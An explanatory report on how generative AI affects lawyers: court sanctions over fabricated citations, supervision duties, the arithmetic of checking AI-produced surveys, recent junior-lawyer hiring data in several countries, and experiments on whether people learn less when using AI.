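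Fabricated authority can reach a court even when several lawyers sign the filings. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings for the company Lexos Media had broken the rule on certifying them, because the filings included fabricated and misrepresented authority. The court released one from further sanctions and punished the other four in proportion to their roles. Each of the five could have looked up the citations before signing.

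Penalties in other cases vary widely. A New York appeals court imposed a $5,000 penalty in the state's first appellate decision on sanctions for misusing generative AI (New York State Bar Association, *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*). A federal judge in New York ended a case because one lawyer had filed false citations, and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

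### What the professional rules require

American lawyers must follow the conduct rules of the states that license them, and most states base theirs on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires competence, and since 2012, under a comment on that rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who uses a language model should therefore know that it can invent cases.

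Two more rules cover supervision. Under Rule 5.1, partners and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the rules. Rule 5.3 sets a similar duty for help from people who aren't lawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in Rule 5.3's title, and the comments on the rule now cover services that rely on technology, according to *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026).

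The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. Lawyers have to understand what a tool can and can't do. ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* explains that the lawyer and the firm remain responsible however independently the tool works. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. The rules require reasonable efforts to supervise, so an article in the National Law Review goes too far in calling the duty "absolute." Richards, Layton & Finger escaped punishment because it had made reasonable efforts.

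Court filings carry a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal courts' rules and its equivalent in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. Will called this duty "nondelegable" and wrote that a lawyer can't meet it by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program.

In July 2026 a British legal taskforce warned that lawyers who refuse to use AI could also face liability, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

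Junior associates have their own professional duties and a job to lose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer who had filed a motion with false citations admitted her "wrongful reliance" and fired her firm's junior attorney. AI has "no license to lose or judgment to train," as Meyers and Adler put it, so the people around it bear all the blame for its mistakes.

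### Doubt and correction

A junior associate can hand over a survey and say that 47 states were clear but Vermont, Utah and Alaska were confusing, so the partner knows where to look. A lawyer can also ask a language model to flag uncertain answers, but the model may state an invented rule as smoothly as a real one, and its confidence ratings can be wrong.

Young lawyers do not always admit their doubts, and older lawyers may hide more serious problems. A federal prosecutor whose filing contained invented quotations told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not mention that he had used AI. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's ethics office found he had intentionally violated his duty of candor. Still, a partner can ask an associate which cases they read and how they found them, and if the associate answers honestly, the partner can judge how far to trust the work.

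People and AI also respond differently to correction. An associate who is corrected for citing an expired rule, as STARA sometimes did in the Stanford test, will probably check expiry dates in the next survey. A language model doesn't usually change when one lawyer corrects it. The correction may last only for that conversation unless the firm adds it to the tool's standing instructions or the developer uses it in training.

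But a developer's fix reaches every user at once. Better instructions alone made STARA's search for federal crimes much more precise, and no partner could improve a whole class of associates that quickly. An unfixed flaw also reaches every user, so several firms could give their clients the same wrong answer.

### Four wrong answers out of fifty

Suppose a system answers each state's question correctly 92 percent of the time. In a fifty-state survey, the expected number of wrong answers is 50 × 0.08, or four. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one state doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, the chance that all fifty answers are right is

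0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percent. A system has to be extremely accurate before a lawyer can expect a clean table.

| Accuracy per state | Expected wrong answers | Chance that all fifty are right |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

The errors probably aren't independent. STARA's misses clustered in certain types of question, so some surveys would be nearly perfect and others much worse. Suppose accuracy is 98 percent on half of all surveys and 86 percent on the other half. The average is still 92 percent, but the chance of a survey with no errors rises to about 18 percent. The less accurate surveys would each have about seven wrong answers, and the lawyer might not know which surveys those were.

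The same arithmetic applies to a person who is right 92 percent of the time. Roberts's comparison is a useful reminder that a partner who relies on an associate's table also accepts some wrong rows. The partner is better off with the associate than with AI only if the associate can say which rows are doubtful.

Without that guidance, spot checks can easily miss mistakes. If four of the fifty answers are wrong and a lawyer checks ten at random, there is a 40 percent chance that all ten will be right. Even if the check finds a mistake, there may be others among the forty unchecked answers. The lawyer can check all fifty or accept the risk. Accepting it may be sensible for a client who only wants a rough idea of where the law is strict. But a retailer that uses the table to set its payroll deadlines could pay dismissed workers late because of one wrong row.

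Checking would take less time if the tool could reliably flag its weakest answers. If ten flagged states included all four mistakes, a lawyer could check just those ten. At seven minutes per state, that would take 70 minutes instead of nearly six hours for all fifty.

### Who does the checking?

It costs clients less to have a junior associate do the checking. At $500 an hour, an associate's six hours of checking cost $3,000. A partner who charges $1,200 an hour would have to finish in two and a half hours, or three minutes per state, to cost the same. Few partners could do that, because experience doesn't make an unfamiliar statute much quicker to find and read. Firms therefore have a good reason to give this work to juniors as long as surveys need checking row by row.

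The case for having senior lawyers check AI's work is stronger when the risk is a bad argument or a missing point. A partner who knows the dispute may see at once that a brief concedes too much, while a junior could confirm every citation and miss the concession. In the trial with Los Angeles court files, law students who reviewed an AI assistant's recommendations were only about a point more accurate than the assistant alone. If fabricated citations keep getting rarer and software finds most of the rest, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will take experience to spot.

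Courts are pushing in the same direction. If the partner who signs a brief must personally make a proper inquiry, an associate's check doesn't relieve the partner of that work, and a client may object to paying for both. Breaching the duty doesn't always lead to punishment, but few partners would want to depend on a judge's leniency. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with false authorities but fined only two of them, imposing $3,000 in sanctions, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

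Surveys, memos and contracts usually go to a client, not a court, so a partner can rely more on an associate's check of them, provided the supervision is reasonable. Juniors will probably compare AI's answers with the sources, while partners judge the arguments and read the main authorities in anything they sign. Young lawyers would keep some work that AI can't yet do safely, but not enough to replace what they lose. In the survey example, even an associate who did all the checking would have six hours of work in place of 24 hours of research.

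## Are new lawyers already finding it harder to get jobs?

Most new lawyers in the United States are still finding jobs. Of those who graduated from law school in 2025, 92.8 percent had work ten months later, the second-highest rate on record. But the largest firms hired fewer new graduates than the year before, and large firms have been shrinking the summer programs from which they choose future associates. The programs began shrinking before AI could do much reliable legal research, and few firms have blamed AI for it.

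### The class of 2025

The most detailed figures come from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), a professional body for people who work in legal careers and recruiting. It collects data on more than 97 percent of graduates from accredited American law schools. It recorded what graduates in the class of 2025 were doing on March 16, 2026, the day before Roberts spoke at Rice.

Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Employment for the Class of 2025* that 84.6 percent of graduates had jobs that require a law license, the highest share since NALP adopted its current categories in 2001. The share was 64.4 percent for the classes of 2012 and 2013, which graduated into the slump after the financial crisis. Only 6.7 percent of employed graduates in the class of 2025 were looking for a different job, compared with 24.6 percent in the class of 2011. Law schools paid for just 1.5 percent of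 the jobs, so their funding did little to raise the total.

The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, collects its own data, with similar results. At 185 schools, the share of graduates in full-time, long-term jobs that require passing the bar exam rose from 82.1 to 83.7 percent, according to the Holloran Center's *Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025*. The share rose even though the number of those jobs fell by 1,716, because the number of graduates fell by 2,734.

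A smaller class also helped NALP's figures. NALP counted 2,716 fewer jobs of all kinds than the year before, but 2,731 fewer graduates. The table shows which employers cut back. Some of the losses are approximate because NALP published only the percentage change for them.

| Employer | Jobs lost since the class of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 941 | −4.5% |
| Government, excluding clerkships | about 670 | −14.6% |
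| Public interest organizations | about 475 | −13.9% |
| Businesses | about 290 | −11.9% |
| Judges (clerkships) | about 290 | −8.3% |
| Schools and universities | 39 | −8.1% |
| All employers | 2,716 | −7.7% |

The federal government accounted for most of the fall in government jobs. It hired 692 graduates, down 37 percent from 1,099, because the Trump administration froze hiring in January 2025 and agencies withdrew offers that students had already accepted. Agencies' honors programs, which recruit new lawyers, took 50 people, down from 317. Many public interest groups also hired less or closed after the government ended their contracts. These losses resulted from political decisions and had little to do with AI.

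Law firms had the largest drop in the number of jobs for new graduates, but only because they hire the most, and their percentage drop was the smallest of any kind of employer in the table. Firms with more than 500 lawyers cut back more sharply than law firms as a whole. They hired 6,588 graduates, about 540 (7.5 percent) fewer than the year before, in their first decline since the class of 2014. These large firms are still the biggest employers of new graduates, hiring about one in five of those with jobs.

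A graduate's chance of starting at one of the largest firms barely changed, from 18.3 percent for the class of 2024 to 18.2 percent for the class of 2025, because the class shrank almost as fast as those firms' hiring. But the smaller class probably didn't cause the decline in hiring, because law firms turn away plenty of students. Only 47 percent of second-round interviews in the 2025 recruiting season led to an offer, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). If the largest firms had wanted another 540 graduates, they could almost certainly have found them.

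Business jobs make up their smallest share of law graduates' jobs in 35 years, which Nikia Gray, NALP's executive director, sees as a possible sign of deeper change. This is weak evidence about lawyers, since only about a third of those business jobs require a law license. According to NALP's report, graduates also usually take fewer jobs outside legal practice when they can find work as lawyers.

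### Firms choose associates years ahead

A summer associate is a law student who works at a firm for a summer, usually between the second and third years of law school. Large firms hire almost all their first-year associates this way, and 96 to 98 percent of summer associates get an offer to return after graduation, according to the Law School Admission Council's *2025 1L Class*. A firm therefore sets the size of its first-year class when it fills its summer program, at least two years before those associates start work.

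| Graduating class | Summer program | Main recruiting season |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2024 | Summer 2023 |
| 2026 | 2025 | Summer 2024 |
| 2027 | 2026 | April to June 2025 |
| 2028 | 2027 | Early 2026, with a peak in January |

The fall of 540 jobs at the largest firms mostly reflects decisions partners made in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Some of them may have expected AI to improve, but the tools they had then could not have replaced much of an associate's work.

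Large firms chose the class of 2025 long before their recent drive to hire engineers, so the size of the class can't be a response to what those engineers are building. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) is therefore misleading. It sets the same figures beside large firms' recruitment of technology specialists, including 14 posts at Cooley, and argues that AI is changing whom firms value.

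The lag has also grown. Firms made 34 percent of their offers before July in 2024 and 85 percent in 2025. In January 2026, nearly eight times as many candidates reached the offer stage as in the previous January, according to Flo Recruit's *Big Law Student Recruiting Mid-March Insights* (2026). Flo Recruit sells recruiting software, and its figure covers only activity on its system. The figure measures how early firms made offers, so it doesn't mean that they hired eight times as many people.

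The students receiving those offers had finished one semester of law school. They will start as associates in late 2028, so firms had to guess how much junior work they would have almost three years later. Flo Recruit's *Law Student Recruiting Mid-Season Insights* (2026) reports that, of 136 recruiters surveyed in early 2026, 4 percent said their offices were completely full for summer 2027 and 27 percent said they hadn't hired anyone. Their answers imply that the average office was about a third full. When Roberts spoke to prospective law students in March, some current students already had the jobs he was describing.

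### Smaller summer programs

Summer programs indicate hiring trends earlier than graduates' jobs do. The average law office had ten second-year summer associates in 2022 and 2023, nine in 2024 and eight in 2025. That was the smallest average since 2020, when the pandemic led many firms to cancel or shrink their programs. At the largest firms, summer classes were the smallest since 2012, according to LSAC.

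The fall from ten to nine came in the summer of 2024, and the largest firms then hired 7.5 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2025. The fall from nine to eight suggests a similar drop for the class of 2026. Another 7.5 percent would mean about 500 fewer jobs. The averages are only a rough guide because NALP rounds them and includes smaller offices, but NALP also expects another decline. Its figures for the class of 2026 should appear in the summer of 2027.

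Firms had reduced the number of summer places, but 97 percent of second-year summer associates in 2025 received an offer to return, the same as the year before.

The outlook for the class of 2027 is less clear. The median office made four offers for its 2026 summer program, down from six the year before and seven the year before that. Four is the fewest NALP has ever recorded. But the total number of offers rose 0.4 percent. The median can fall while the total holds steady if a few big offices make more offers.

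Students also accepted a larger share of their offers, 52 percent, up from 49 percent a year earlier. Combined with a 0.4 percent rise in the number of offers, that would mean 6 to 7 percent more acceptances. The 2026 summer programs may therefore have grown slightly despite the record-low median, unless changes in which offices answered the survey distorted the comparison.

That would count against the view that AI is steadily cutting junior hiring, because firms made those offers in 2025, when AI was much better than in 2023. It would also fit a correction that had mostly ended. One season is too little evidence to choose between those explanations, particularly as the tools have improved a great deal since then.

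The next large set of figures will cover the 2027 summer programs. NALP's *2026 Survey of Legal Employers on Summer Program Recruiting* (2026) asked firms to reply by August 21. NALP published last season's in January, so the new results will probably appear in early 2027.

Some large firms raised their starting salaries from $225,000 to $235,000 in June 2026, which suggests they still want new associates. But they may want fewer of them and be willing to pay more for the ones they think are best.

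The median starting salary at law firms fell by 3.1 percent to $155,000 for the class of 2025, mainly because fewer of the jobs were at the largest firms, which pay the most. At firms of most sizes, salaries stayed the same or rose.

### The reasons firms give

MinterEllison, one of Australia's largest law firms, has come closest to confirming Roberts's fears. It cut its graduate intake for 2025–26 from 104 to 72, or 31 percent. Rachel Banks, its chief people officer, said that AI was making some of the routine work that graduates start on more efficient and that demand was shifting toward complex matters, so the firm had taken a "more targeted approach to intake" (Robbie, 2026, *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*).

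Banks's two reasons may be related. The shift toward complex work is partly an effect of AI if clients are using AI to handle simple matters themselves instead of sending them to the firm, but not if they simply have harder problems than before. Banks also said that client demand remained strong, so a general lack of work is an unlikely explanation.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Norton Rose Fulbright, Allens and Mallesons, four other large firms in Australia, also reduced their graduate numbers. They said AI was not the main driver and pointed to factors such as seasonal variation and earlier over-hiring, according to an extract from the *Australian Financial Review* in beSpacific's *Minters breaks the big law silence*. Later coverage reported this as a denial that AI was to blame, but a firm could have taken AI into account without it being the main reason.

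The rest of the Australian market is mixed. Clayton Utz expects about 64 graduates next year, down from 72, and says it chose a smaller intake to give each graduate more substantial work. Corrs Chambers Westgarth expects around 90, in line with recent years, and Macpherson Kelley also plans no change, according to *How AI is changing the way BigLaw firms are training graduates* (Taylor, 2026). Corrs's steady intake suggests that AI is not forcing large cuts at every firm with access to it.

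Outsiders will find these statements hard to check. A firm that attributes a smaller intake to AI can look efficient to clients, while one that blames over-hiring admits a past mistake but reassures students that it still wants them. MinterEllison's explanation is more credible than most because it was likely to worry the people the firm wants to recruit, and it did. Sydney Law School's dean told Robbie that students were anxious about the market.

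Predictions of much bigger losses are less well supported. In LSJ's *AI to slash graduate law jobs over next decade*, a business futurist said that more than 10,000 legal roles could disappear in Australia by 2036, many of them junior, but the article gives no calculation for that number. Another futurist in the same article was "highly sceptical" of such forecasts.

In the United Kingdom, the number of trainee places at law firms has fallen slightly. Most people who want to become solicitors, the lawyers who advise clients and run cases, have traditionally spent two years as trainees at a firm. Legal Cheek counted 2,549 trainee places advertised by 109 firms in its latest list, down 1.7 percent from 2,593. Twenty-five firms increased their numbers, 24 reduced them and 60 made no change.

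Linklaters cut its intake from 100 places to 60, accounting for 40 of the net loss of 44. Freshfields, Pinsent Masons and Kennedys also made large cuts, but growth at other firms offset nearly all of those losses. American firms in London were among those expanding. Gibson Dunn went from 15 places to 25, and Simpson Thacher started a program with ten.

Legal Cheek attributes the cut mainly to apprenticeships, which let people qualify over six years without going to university first. Linklaters takes about six apprentices a year, so roughly 40 will have joined by the time the first group qualifies. But the firm is cutting 40 trainees from each year's intake, and trainees stay for two years, so it will eventually have 80 fewer trainees at any one time and fewer than 40 apprentices. Apprentices may explain part of the cut, but there will be too few to replace all those trainees.

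In its statement, Linklaters describes the apprenticeships as a way to widen access and says it regularly reviews its intake to meet future needs. It doesn't mention AI. A firm might say the same thing if it expected AI to reduce its need for trainees or if it was worried about the British economy.

Trainee places are also only one way into the profession. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reported that paralegal vacancies had dropped by more than 60 percent since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Paralegals assist lawyers without being qualified, and many British graduates take these jobs while they look for a traineeship. AI could well have reduced the routine work they do. But a fall in advertised vacancies can also mean people are staying longer in their jobs, and the comparison with solicitors doesn't distinguish between these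 explanations.

Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London* (2025) reported that the large London-based firm was cutting jobs that support its lawyers. AI was one factor, and another was that the firm could do such work more cheaply in Poland, India and Newcastle. Its intake of trainee lawyers stayed at 100, the highest on Legal Cheek's list. The firm has still become a common example of AI cutting legal jobs, and Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) cited its job cuts as evidence that major firms were adjusting their headcount.

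Reports about American firms are vaguer. According to a 2025 market report cited by Axios, firms had slowed their hiring of associates or shrunk their summer programs, which agrees with NALP's numbers. Axios didn't name any firm that had done so because of AI. Large American firms have said much less publicly about why their summer classes are smaller than MinterEllison said about its graduate intake.

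The most recent warning is *Because of AI*, an article by Shafir in the Israeli business newspaper *Globes* on December 3, 2026. It reported that half of Israel's large law firms were expected to cut trainee recruitment in March, by dozens of places in total, because of the arrival of AI tools. If the cuts happen, this will be one of the first times that several firms in one country have cut trainee recruitment at the same time because of AI.

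### Other explanations for the cuts

The simplest explanation for the American decline is that firms had hired too many people. They competed fiercely for associates in 2021 and 2022, when clients were making many deals. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to above 5 percent by mid-2023, which made borrowing for acquisitions more expensive. Firms that had hired for the boom then had more associates than they needed.

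When summer hiring fell in the 2024 season, the ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer* attributed the drop to this overstaffing, an uncertain economy and a shift toward experienced lawyers. The timing supports that explanation, because firms had already begun making fewer offers in 2023, when they had good reason to correct their earlier hiring and little reason to think that AI could do associates' work.

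Legal hiring has declined like this before. Gray notes that law firms cut back after the financial crisis, and again around 2015 because of new technology and competition from cheaper legal service providers. The 2015 decline ended, and the largest firms went from hiring about 3,950 graduates from the class of 2014 to more than 7,100 from the class of 2024. After ten years of such growth, a normal correction could easily produce a fall of 540.

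James Leipold, who ran NALP for more than 18 years, wrote in *The Job Market for New Law Grads* that uncertainty over generative AI and its effect on firms' business model had significantly reduced recruiting at large firms. NALP's own report is more cautious. Gray calls it an open question whether the decline is a temporary correction or the start of a structural change driven partly by AI.

Leipold's argument is persuasive on one point, which is that AI can reduce hiring before it does much legal work. Suppose a firm recruiting in January 2026 thinks it might need 60 to 100 first-year associates in late 2028, depending on how AI develops. If it hires 100 and needs only 60, it will pay 40 associates without enough work $235,000 each, or $9.4 million a year. If it hires 60 and needs 100, it can try to recruit experienced lawyers from other firms. The cautious choice is to hire fewer students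 now, and early recruiting makes that choice more attractive because the firm has to guess further ahead.

Some evidence fits this pattern. NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) reported strong growth in firms' hiring of lawyers from other employers, while summer classes were shrinking. The late 2025 survey by Citi and Hildebrandt found that far more firms planned to add associates than to expand their first-year classes. A general fall in demand for legal work would probably hurt both experienced and new lawyers.

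But firms may prefer experienced lawyers for other reasons. Experienced lawyers can bring in money from their first week, which is useful to a firm unsure about the economy, and firms were already moving toward them in 2024. A firm that hired too many first-year associates in 2022 and then cut back might also be short of lawyers with two or three years' experience. The shift fits Leipold's explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused it.

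Outsourcing could also reduce junior hiring. Clifford Chance's lower-cost offices take over support work, and outside companies can review documents for less than a law firm would charge. AI may speed up outsourcing by letting a small team handle more documents, or reverse it by making software cheaper than the overseas team. Either way, the work no longer goes to associates, and employment figures don't distinguish between work lost to outsourcing and work lost to AI.

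The number of graduates could matter more than any of this. In 2025, law school applications reached their highest level in nearly 15 years, according to the ABA Journal's *Record-setting employment rate for class of 2024 law grads comes with asterisk*. Larger classes will graduate in 2027 and 2028. If a class the size of 2024's had found only as many jobs as the class of 2025 did, its employment rate would have been about 86 percent instead of 92.8 percent.

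That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because employers would probably fill some extra jobs if more graduates were available. Still, it shows that new lawyers could have a much harder time finding work even if employers don't cut hiring further. Some would no doubt blame AI. So far, class size has helped graduates, since a smaller class in 2025 offset much of that year's fall in jobs.

### Young workers in other occupations

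Studies of the wider labor market can compare jobs that AI could do with jobs that it couldn't, which makes it easier to separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy. Researchers in three countries published such studies in the second half of 2026, but lawyers barely appear in any of them.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the United States in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI can do many of its tasks. As its title indicates, the paper did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. The gap affected people at the start of their careers, as Roberts expected for lawyers.

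But few people that young are lawyers. An American who starts college at 18 and takes no breaks will finish four years of college and three years of law school at about 25. Most junior associates are therefore too old for the study's youngest group, which is more likely to include paralegals and legal assistants. The result is relevant to Roberts's warning because it suggests that AI can hurt beginners first, but it doesn't measure what has happened to new lawyers.

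The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not fallen noticeably. Hiring can fall sharply with little effect on headcount. If a firm with 1,000 lawyers hires 80 graduates in a year instead of 100, its hiring drops by 20 percent but its headcount by only 2 percent.

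The French figures are weak evidence about junior lawyers, though. Most junior lawyers at French firms are self-employed, even if they work full-time for one firm, so a count of permanent hires would leave out nearly all of them.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada had fallen even in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weaker economy, must explain at least part of the decline. Lawyers are too small a share of Canadian workers to have much effect on an economy-wide result, so hiring at law firms could have risen or fallen.

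A similar comparison within the legal profession would be more useful, and the class of 2025 offers a crude one. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 7.5 percent fewer graduates, while firms with ten lawyers or fewer hired only 1 to 2 percent fewer. The difference may not be due to AI. Large firms can spend far more on it, but they had also expanded their graduate hiring much faster since 2021 and had more to cut back. A fairer test would compare how summer associate hiring changed at large firms that had grown at the same rate but adopted AI at different times.

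## How will new lawyers learn if AI does the early work?

Junior associates learn to judge legal work partly by doing a lot of it, and AI can now do much of the simplest work. In experiments, people tend to learn less when AI does a task for them, but about as much or more when they use it to understand the task. Nobody has yet followed junior lawyers long enough to know how AI will affect their skills.

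### What routine work teaches

An associate who surveys fifty states' laws on final wages by hand will probably notice by the twentieth state that the deadline for payment can depend on whether the worker quit or lost the job, and that an exception may be in a different section from the rule. When an AI tool later reports a deadline with no exceptions, that associate has a reason to look again that someone who has only seen finished tables may lack.

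Hanley (2025) makes this point about law students, who start to become experts by doing the synthesis and written explanation that they can now hand to a language model. Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, extends it to the whole profession, because the rules that make lawyers responsible for AI's work assume that there will always be expert lawyers to check it. In UChicago News' *Law School updates curriculum to prepare UChicago students for AI era*, a cochair of the law school's AI committee compared supervising AI to supervising a junior attorney and said that to do it "you have to be the expert yourself."

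Checking AI's work does teach something. In the earlier example, the associate still spends six hours reading fifty statutes. But reading a provision that a tool has found is easier than finding it, and it gives the associate no practice in confirming that a state has no such law.

### Who pays for the training?

Clients used to pay for much of this training, though their bills didn't list it separately. An associate who did the whole survey by hand learned from the work while producing the client's table. With AI, the client pays for 17.5 fewer hours. If the firm wants the associate to spend those hours learning, it has to pay for them itself, at a cost of $4,375 at $250 an hour.

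A firm may hesitate to do that because the associate can leave and take the skill to a rival. Economists call this general training, meaning training that is useful to many employers. Suppose a firm gives up $200,000 in billing to train one associate, who then brings in an extra $60,000 in profit a year for five years. If the associate stays for all five, the firm gains $300,000 and comes out $100,000 ahead. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the associate leaves before each of those years, the expected gain is

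$60,000 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) ≈ $161,000

and the firm loses about $39,000. The training is still worth $300,000 to the profession, because the associate's later employers get the rest of the benefit. With these figures, the firm breaks even only if the chance of leaving is about 13 percent a year or less.

Lawyers often change firms. The data company Firm Prospects recorded 8,804 moves between firms among the 200 highest-grossing American firms in the first half of 2026, including moves by partners as well as associates, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026). Firms can't make their lawyers agree not to join a competitor, because the profession's conduct rules generally prohibit such agreements.

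In many trades, beginners pay for their own training by accepting low wages, but large law firms offer new associates as much as $235,000 a year. A firm known for good training may attract better recruits, which gives it some return on that training even when associates leave. Many large firms already plan to hire associates trained at other firms, which is cheaper than training their own but can't work if every firm does it.

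Daniel Schwarcz, who helped run the Minnesota experiment on memos, said in the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that many firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. He acknowledged that this was "a little bit cynical."

### How much did the old work teach?

The obvious reply is that much junior work taught very little. Associates who spent nights at financial printers lost nothing important when technology ended the practice. An associate probably learns a good deal from the first ten leases in a document review, but much less from the four hundredth. If AI took over only the repetition, juniors could spend the time on work that teaches them more.

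AI can also provide practice and feedback that partners and professors are too busy to give. Daniel Linna of Northwestern's law school said a professor might question each student only one to three times in a course, while an AI tutor could offer "unlimited repetitions" (Bloomberg Government, *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026).

AI can probably explain the law well enough for new lawyers. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a contract law study, professors flagged 3.5 percent of AI's answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers. One professor had almost 40 percent of their answers flagged. But the study measured professors' opinions of the answers, not what students learned from them. A student who reads an excellent explanation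 may still be unable to work out the next problem alone.

### Do people learn less with AI?

The Minnesota experiment is the most relevant. In the first of its four tasks, students wrote a memo with or without AI. They then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or source materials, and wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's facts, again without AI.

Students who had used AI at first wrote better second memos once they lost it, and their understanding of the law had not suffered, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Before the experiment, the professors had registered a prediction that these students would do worse without AI.

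Schwarcz said on the podcast that the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped students understand the law, and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. Another possible explanation is that the AI group had better notes, since students could consult their first memo while writing the second. The closed-book questions test learning more directly, and the results at least showed no harm from using AI.

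A critic suggested that students without AI hadn't had enough time to absorb the materials. One of the professors replied, in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), that the sources came to only 12 pages and that students without AI used an average of 69 of their 75 minutes, which he took as a sign that the time was adequate. But an average so close to the limit could also mean that many students were rushed.

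The professors also told the AI group how to use the tool. Students had it draft the rule, then read the sources themselves, checked the draft against them and asked follow-up questions. An associate with a deadline may skip most of these steps. Schwarcz said a different design might well have produced the result he had expected. He also said the experiment lasted only about three hours, so it can't show what years of using AI would do.

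A trial with programmers had the opposite result. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, a set of ready-made code. Anthropic, which published a summary of the work, recruited 52 mostly junior engineers. They had 35 minutes to build two features. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

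The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. That is worrying for law firms, because finding errors is the work juniors are most likely to keep. Anthropic sells AI to programmers and had little commercial reason to want this result.

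The engineers' scores varied greatly with how they used the assistant.

| How the engineers used AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
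| Started with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33 percent. These groups are small, and the engineers chose their own methods, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen better methods. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show how much anyone remembered later.

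In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI, and two-thirds of those did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterward, the group with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the group without, which scored 56.3 percent. A week later, the group with access was still 5.1 points ahead.

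The economists estimate that cheating, which was more common in the AI group, could explain up to about a third of the initial gain. They also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and separated those who used it to explain things from those who had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote much better essays while they had AI, but that advantage had vanished a week later. Those who used it for explanations wrote essays that were hardly better at the time, but their gains on the tests lasted.

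Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 13 other experiments. On average, learning with AI raised scores on later work done without it by a modest 0.18 standard deviations. Some experiments found losses, often where AI could do the practice for the learner. In one, high school students solved more practice problems with GPT-4 but did worse on the exam. Bloomberg Government reported that Julian Nyarko of Stanford's law school cited a Cornell study in which people who used AI on one task did worse and gave up sooner on the next.

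These experiments mostly measure learning in a fixed amount of time, and Contractor and Reyes warn that AI may lead people to spend less time on the work. If a survey takes a law firm associate 6.5 hours instead of 24, the associate would have to learn about 3.7 times as much per hour to learn the same amount from it. No experiment has found a gain near that large. An associate can still learn more overall by spending the saved hours on other instructive work, but only if the firm has some to give.

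Some evidence comes from people who practiced over several years, though they weren't lawyers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice associated with AI was linked to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached the teams for two major international contests. One explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who have used it to practice more, not less. The study only observed what users chose to do, so it can't show that AI caused the difference.

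Law firms could collect better evidence of whether their associates are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current measures of AI use are much better for tracking how people apply the skills they have than whether they are gaining new ones. A firm knows how many hours its associates billed and which tools they opened. To find out what they had learned, it would have to occasionally assign some work to be done without AI and compare the results over time.

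### What firms are doing

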